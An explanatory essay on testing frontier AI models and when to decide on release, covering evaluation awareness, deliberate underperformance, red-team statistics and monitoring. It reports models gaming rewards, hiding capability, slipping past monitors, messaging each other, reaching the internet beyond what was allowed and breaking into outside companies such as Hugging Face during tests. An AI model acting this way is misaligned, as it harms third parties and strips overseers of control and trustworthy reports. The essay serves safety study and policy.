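Models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked them questions about which was which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best, Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model tested did best, and all three companies have since released newer models.

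Many tests are also very easy for models to identify. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly detected obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted. Evaluators usually check whether it does by reading its written reasoning. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 mentioned that it was being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. The news site Forkast reported rates of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was at least 41%. A fall in this rate isn't necessarily good news. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a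 test.

How far this awareness changes behaviour is much less clear. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* found that GPT-5 deceived less in environments where it mentioned testing more, but the pattern disappeared when Apollo compared samples within the same environment. Apollo therefore stopped treating the link as clear evidence that GPT-5 was behaving well for the testers, though it still couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in tests than in use. Experimental results are also mixed. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so evaluators can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount.

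One remedy is to make tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues had models continue real conversations, the rates of awareness were within 2.6 times those in normal use. This is harder to do for agents, because they act on files and websites that may have changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

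Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied represented tests and real use differently somewhere in those calculations. Li and colleagues report that suppressing such signals has changed safety-related behaviour in several experiments. Suppressing them gives developers a rough idea of how a model might act if it treated a test as real use, but it requires access to the model's internals.

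### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have observed this in experiments, but those experiments don't show that released models commonly do it. Successful attempts are hard to detect because they look like honest failures. OpenAI's monitor missed most of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made when told to fail secretly.

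Evaluators look for inconsistent results, such as a model failing easy questions but answering harder ones. They can also train the model further on the task and see whether its score rises more than the training should explain. If they still aren't sure, they can assume the model is as capable as its general abilities suggest.

### What can a clean result prove?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the worth of safety benchmarks depends on how rare the harm is, though some critics conclude from these problems that the benchmarks are nearly worthless. The table gives the chance that a model that gives harmful answers at the rate in the first column will pass a test without giving any.

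| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% |

AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520 prompts. A perfect score on it is good evidence that harmful answers are rarer than 1 in 100, but it provides almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers. Even the first conclusion holds only if the prompts are independent and resemble what people will really ask.

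Skilled attackers can provide more evidence about a model's safety than a long list of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, one attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response would be for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

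More data can't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, because tests showed that it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything. A model with similar access could do great damage even if it failed every test of stealth.

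The sceptics are therefore right that tests like these can't establish that a model is safe in general. OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card six days after release that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Tests are much better at finding reasons not to release a model, because a serious fault is real even if the test that found it was narrow or unrealistic. SecureBio needed only one set of requests to find the weak refusals that OpenAI then fixed before release.

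### When is a clean result good enough?

A test can improve a developer's decision about release without proving that the model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing it is worth +5 if safe and −100 if dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. Without a test, releasing it is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 on average, so the developer should hold it back.

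Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe, and 810 of those pass. Of the 100 dangerous ones, 20 pass. Releasing every model that passes gains 4,050 and loses 2,000, an average net gain of 2.05 per model tested. The test makes release worthwhile even though it misses a fifth of the dangerous models.

| Policy | Chance that a released model is dangerous | Average value |
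|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | No release | 0 |
| Release without a test | 10% | −5.5 |
| Release after a clean result, test catches 80% | 2.4% | +2.05 |
| Release after a clean result, test catches 50% | 5.8% | −0.95 |

If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, 50 of them pass and the same policy is worth −0.95, so the developer should hold the model back even after a clean result. The policy breaks even when the test catches about 60%.

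These values are illustrative, and people disagree about the real ones. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. If only 2% of models were dangerous, releasing without a test would be worth +2.9, and the 80% test would raise that to about +4. A developer that expected to bear only a fifth of the damage would value an untested release at +2.5, even though everyone together would lose 5.5.

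The share of dangerous models that a test catches may be the hardest number to find. Kaur recommends measuring it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish the result. That result could still be too high if the model being evaluated recognises tests and the known dangerous model didn't. For example, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of dangerous models catches only 53% if a third of them recognise it and always pass, which is below the break-even point.

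### What does monitoring after release add?

After release, developers can see how a model behaves in far more situations than they could test beforehand. A test with 520 prompts would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but the fault would appear about ten times in a million real conversations. Monitoring can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as users' complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

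It also lets developers correct their methods. Williams and colleagues found that their forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low only because they measured the real rate in the same way. OpenAI turned the Hugging Face incident into a new test of whether models stay within their assigned targets. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models because the incidents in its own cybersecurity tests made it less certain. It also extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

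In the worked example, monitoring could make a weak test good enough. Suppose the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, but monitoring lets the developer withdraw a dangerous one early, which cuts the loss from 100 to 40. Releasing after a clean result is then worth +2.05, the same as with the better test. Release would be worthwhile with any monitoring that keeps the loss below 81.

Whether monitoring can do this depends on the kind of harm. A developer can fix rude or sycophantic behaviour within days, with little harm to most users. But it can't take back instructions for a weapon from someone who has already copied them, and it can't monitor private copies of an open-weight model at all. Monitors also miss things, and agreements with business customers may prevent the developer from monitoring some conversations. For the worst harms, the loss could stay close to 100 even with good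 monitoring, and the developer would still need a test that catches most dangerous models before release.

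## Is public release the right moment to decide?

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer trains it, tests its most dangerous abilities and often lets staff use it. If the model does serious damage during that time, a check at release comes too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

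### The argument against waiting

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can harm the public before it has any customers. It compares AI models with cars and medical devices, which manufacturers test before selling because the main danger is to the customer. METR accepts that testing before release suits dangers that come from a model's users, such as cybercrime.

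One danger is that somebody could steal a model's weights once it exists, even if the developer ends all public and internal use of it. Employees could also secretly use a powerful model for their own ends. The model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

METR concludes that developers should forecast what their next models will be able to do, and test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use. It also wants them to secure their model weights before building more powerful models, disclose how they make these decisions and protect whistleblowers. Governments require strict security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone uses the results. METR would still keep testing models before public release, which it considers probably necessary but insufficient.

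Apollo Research also argues that a company may use its best model internally for a long time, or never release it, because the model can automate the company's own research and help it get ahead of its rivals, out of sight of outside overseers. In July 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He reasoned that a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

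Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs. Developers know their own runs better, but detecting scheming isn't central to building a product, so a specialist group could develop that skill by working with several companies. Apollo also thinks such a group could examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. It says this will work only if many developers take part.

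There is also a commercial argument for deciding earlier. Just before a launch, a company has customers waiting and has already paid for the training, so stopping is expensive. A problem found earlier can be much cheaper to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training and piling on caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Companies can still stop late, but OpenAI lost a planned launch when it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

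### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't intend to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, often in settings where OpenAI had allowed neither. The first message dates from May 12. An internal team saw some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't know how significant it was.

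On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system and restarted the cyber tests, but by July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

From July 10, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests after another alarm on July 19, and disclosed its involvement two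 days later. One of the internal research models drove most of the activity, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Much of this effort was pointless even as a way to cheat, because most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had found it. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Removing those tasks, or giving the agents an acceptable way to give up, would probably have reduced the pressure to look elsewhere.

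A check at release couldn't have prevented the incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. In one respect the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been in ChatGPT, because the agents ran without ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. When OpenAI later tested whether models attack the systems around ExploitGym, adding these protections could reduce such attacks more than 100-fold.

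OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The June alarm also shows that detecting a problem isn't enough if the people on call can let the test continue.

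OpenAI changed that rule and now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also extending its monitoring, isolating risky work more strictly, and training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, and it found the fourth in August.

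All four happened in tests built by the security company Irregular. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
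| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Entered unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Anthropic hasn't yet analysed this case as closely |

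Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

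Anthropic believes that the obvious safeguard, cutting the internet connection, would have prevented all four incidents. Its alignment tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious, but they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no legitimate solution. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A release check that included this exercise would probably have revealed the problem, so the content of Anthropic's tests contributed to the failure at least as much as their timing did.

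When Anthropic tried monitoring on the recorded incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also treated the model's repeated claims about a simulation as true.

Anthropic resumed the cyber tests with live monitoring and stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to disconnect their tests from the internet by default, check that each task has a solution, and tell the model explicitly which systems it may attack. METR agreed to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found no other cases this severe.

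Other testers had similar problems. AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it was supposed to have internet access. OpenAI disclosed two incidents at outside testing partners, separate from the Hugging Face one.

These cases strongly support METR's warning about models that act in unintended ways before release. They provide much less evidence about the other two dangers, stolen weights and employees misusing a model, because neither company described either one. They also complicate METR's advice to test for dangerous abilities earlier, because the tests themselves caused the harm. Developers who follow that advice also need to secure their test environments earlier.

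### Decisions before release

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber ability. During the pause, it attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. When the pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

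Nolan (2026) reported two weeks later that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. It had stopped higher-risk parts of its training for several weeks. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, well before it knew of the incidents. During that freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including faults that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

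The next decision is whether employees can use the model. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release. Testing before internal use is better than waiting until release, but it would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident, because the agents first reached the internet during training.

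In September, OpenAI proposed a decision that comes earlier still. OpenAI wants developers to write a safety case, or something close to one, before they start or continue any leading reinforcement learning run. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, describes the procedure:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are good enough.
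2. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissent, looking for gaps and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as they find a problem that could undermine the case.

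On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's process for releases, in which leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If the rules had been in force in late May, the discovery that agents could reach the internet should have triggered a pause about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still introducing the rules when it published them. The guidelines would let the board's safety committee and auditors examine the documents. They would also require public findings after a serious incident, but apparently wouldn't require OpenAI to publish the safety case for an ordinary run.

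METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, isn't tied to a particular decision. It covered developers' most capable internal models in February and March, so it is much better suited to Apollo's concern about models that are kept internal. Its weakness is that it lags behind new models. OpenAI began training the main model in the Hugging Face incident in May or June, so even a perfect account of February and March would have missed it.

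The law is only beginning to cover internal use. California requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. In the EU, a developer's duty to report serious incidents begins when it puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web, so the duty may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI might still have had to report Sol's part in the incident. OpenAI's framework for complying with both sets of rules includes internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they get around human oversight.

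### Why keep a check at release?

Hobbhahn's claim is convincing for a model that causes harm by itself, but much less convincing for one that helps people cause harm. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon is far more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it than when a few thousand vetted employees can.

Suppose a model gives dangerously useful help once in every million conversations. If 5,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day, this will happen about once every ten days, probably to someone with no bad intentions. If 100 million members of the public each have one conversation a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. A release check is the last chance to find the fault before that increase.

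Some faults also arise only when the product is nearly finished. The weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra were in a late version of the model, and the sycophancy in GPT-4o came from an update to a model that was already released. Earlier tests of the underlying model would probably have missed both problems.

A release date helps outside evaluators too, because it gives them a deadline and a definite model to test. But testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks, and often had to share limited access with other testers. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan attributed these problems to evaluators' dependence on the companies' goodwill. Moving the tests earlier wouldn't remove that dependence, because outsiders need even more cooperation to examine a training run. This is why the terms of OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots matter.

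For an open-weight model, the final check matters more than any other, because the developer can reverse a bad decision about internal use but not the publication of the weights.

### One check or several?

A company doesn't have to choose a single moment. The main options work against different dangers:

| Approach | Danger it is best at catching | Main cost | Who normally sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
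| One check at release | Misuse by the public and faults in the finished product | A delayed launch | Company leaders first, then the public in a shorter version |
| Repeated checks during training and internal use | Problems that would be harder to fix later, or that affect only internal models | Staff time, false alarms and paused research | Mainly staff, sometimes a board committee or embedded assessor |
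| Continuous monitoring | Incidents that develop within hours or days | Roughly a fifth of the computing it covers, by OpenAI's estimate | Security and research staff |
| Periodic risk reports | Risks that grow gradually across all of a company's models | Experts' time, and evidence that is weeks or months old | Staff and reviewers, then the public in an edited version |

Extra checks don't always add much safety. Suppose each test catches half of all dangerous models. Five independent tests would catch about 97%, but five tests that all miss the same models would still catch only half. Anthropic could have repeated its alignment tests every week without finding the problem with Mythos 5, because none of them included a situation in which it would appear.

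Repeated checks also raise more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, a safe model has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in five tests. If every alarm stops training for two weeks, the five tests will delay a safe model by a week on average. That delay seems reasonable for a model that could break into other companies, but a developer may respond by making its tests more lenient. To avoid unnecessary checks, AISI suggests testing when the risk is likely to have changed, such as when a model in training beats the previous best, a released model gets important new tools, or outside research lets people get more out of an existing model.

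The main disadvantage of deciding earlier is that the decision can stay secret. A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model to the public, but it can pause or restart a training run without telling anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic described their summer pauses after public incidents, and Anthropic revealed its February rollback six months later. Periodic reports are the best remedy, because a company has to publish one even if it releases nothing. Anthropic's reports, which already cover some internal models, could also list each decision since the last report to pause, restart or expand the use of a model, with enough evidence for readers to judge it.

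No periodic report would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because only about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first use of Hugging Face's servers. Continuous monitoring might have worked in time if somebody had been ready to stop the test. For dangers of this kind, developers need to make their first important decision before they give a model tools and a possible route to the internet, which may be months before they decide whether to sell it.
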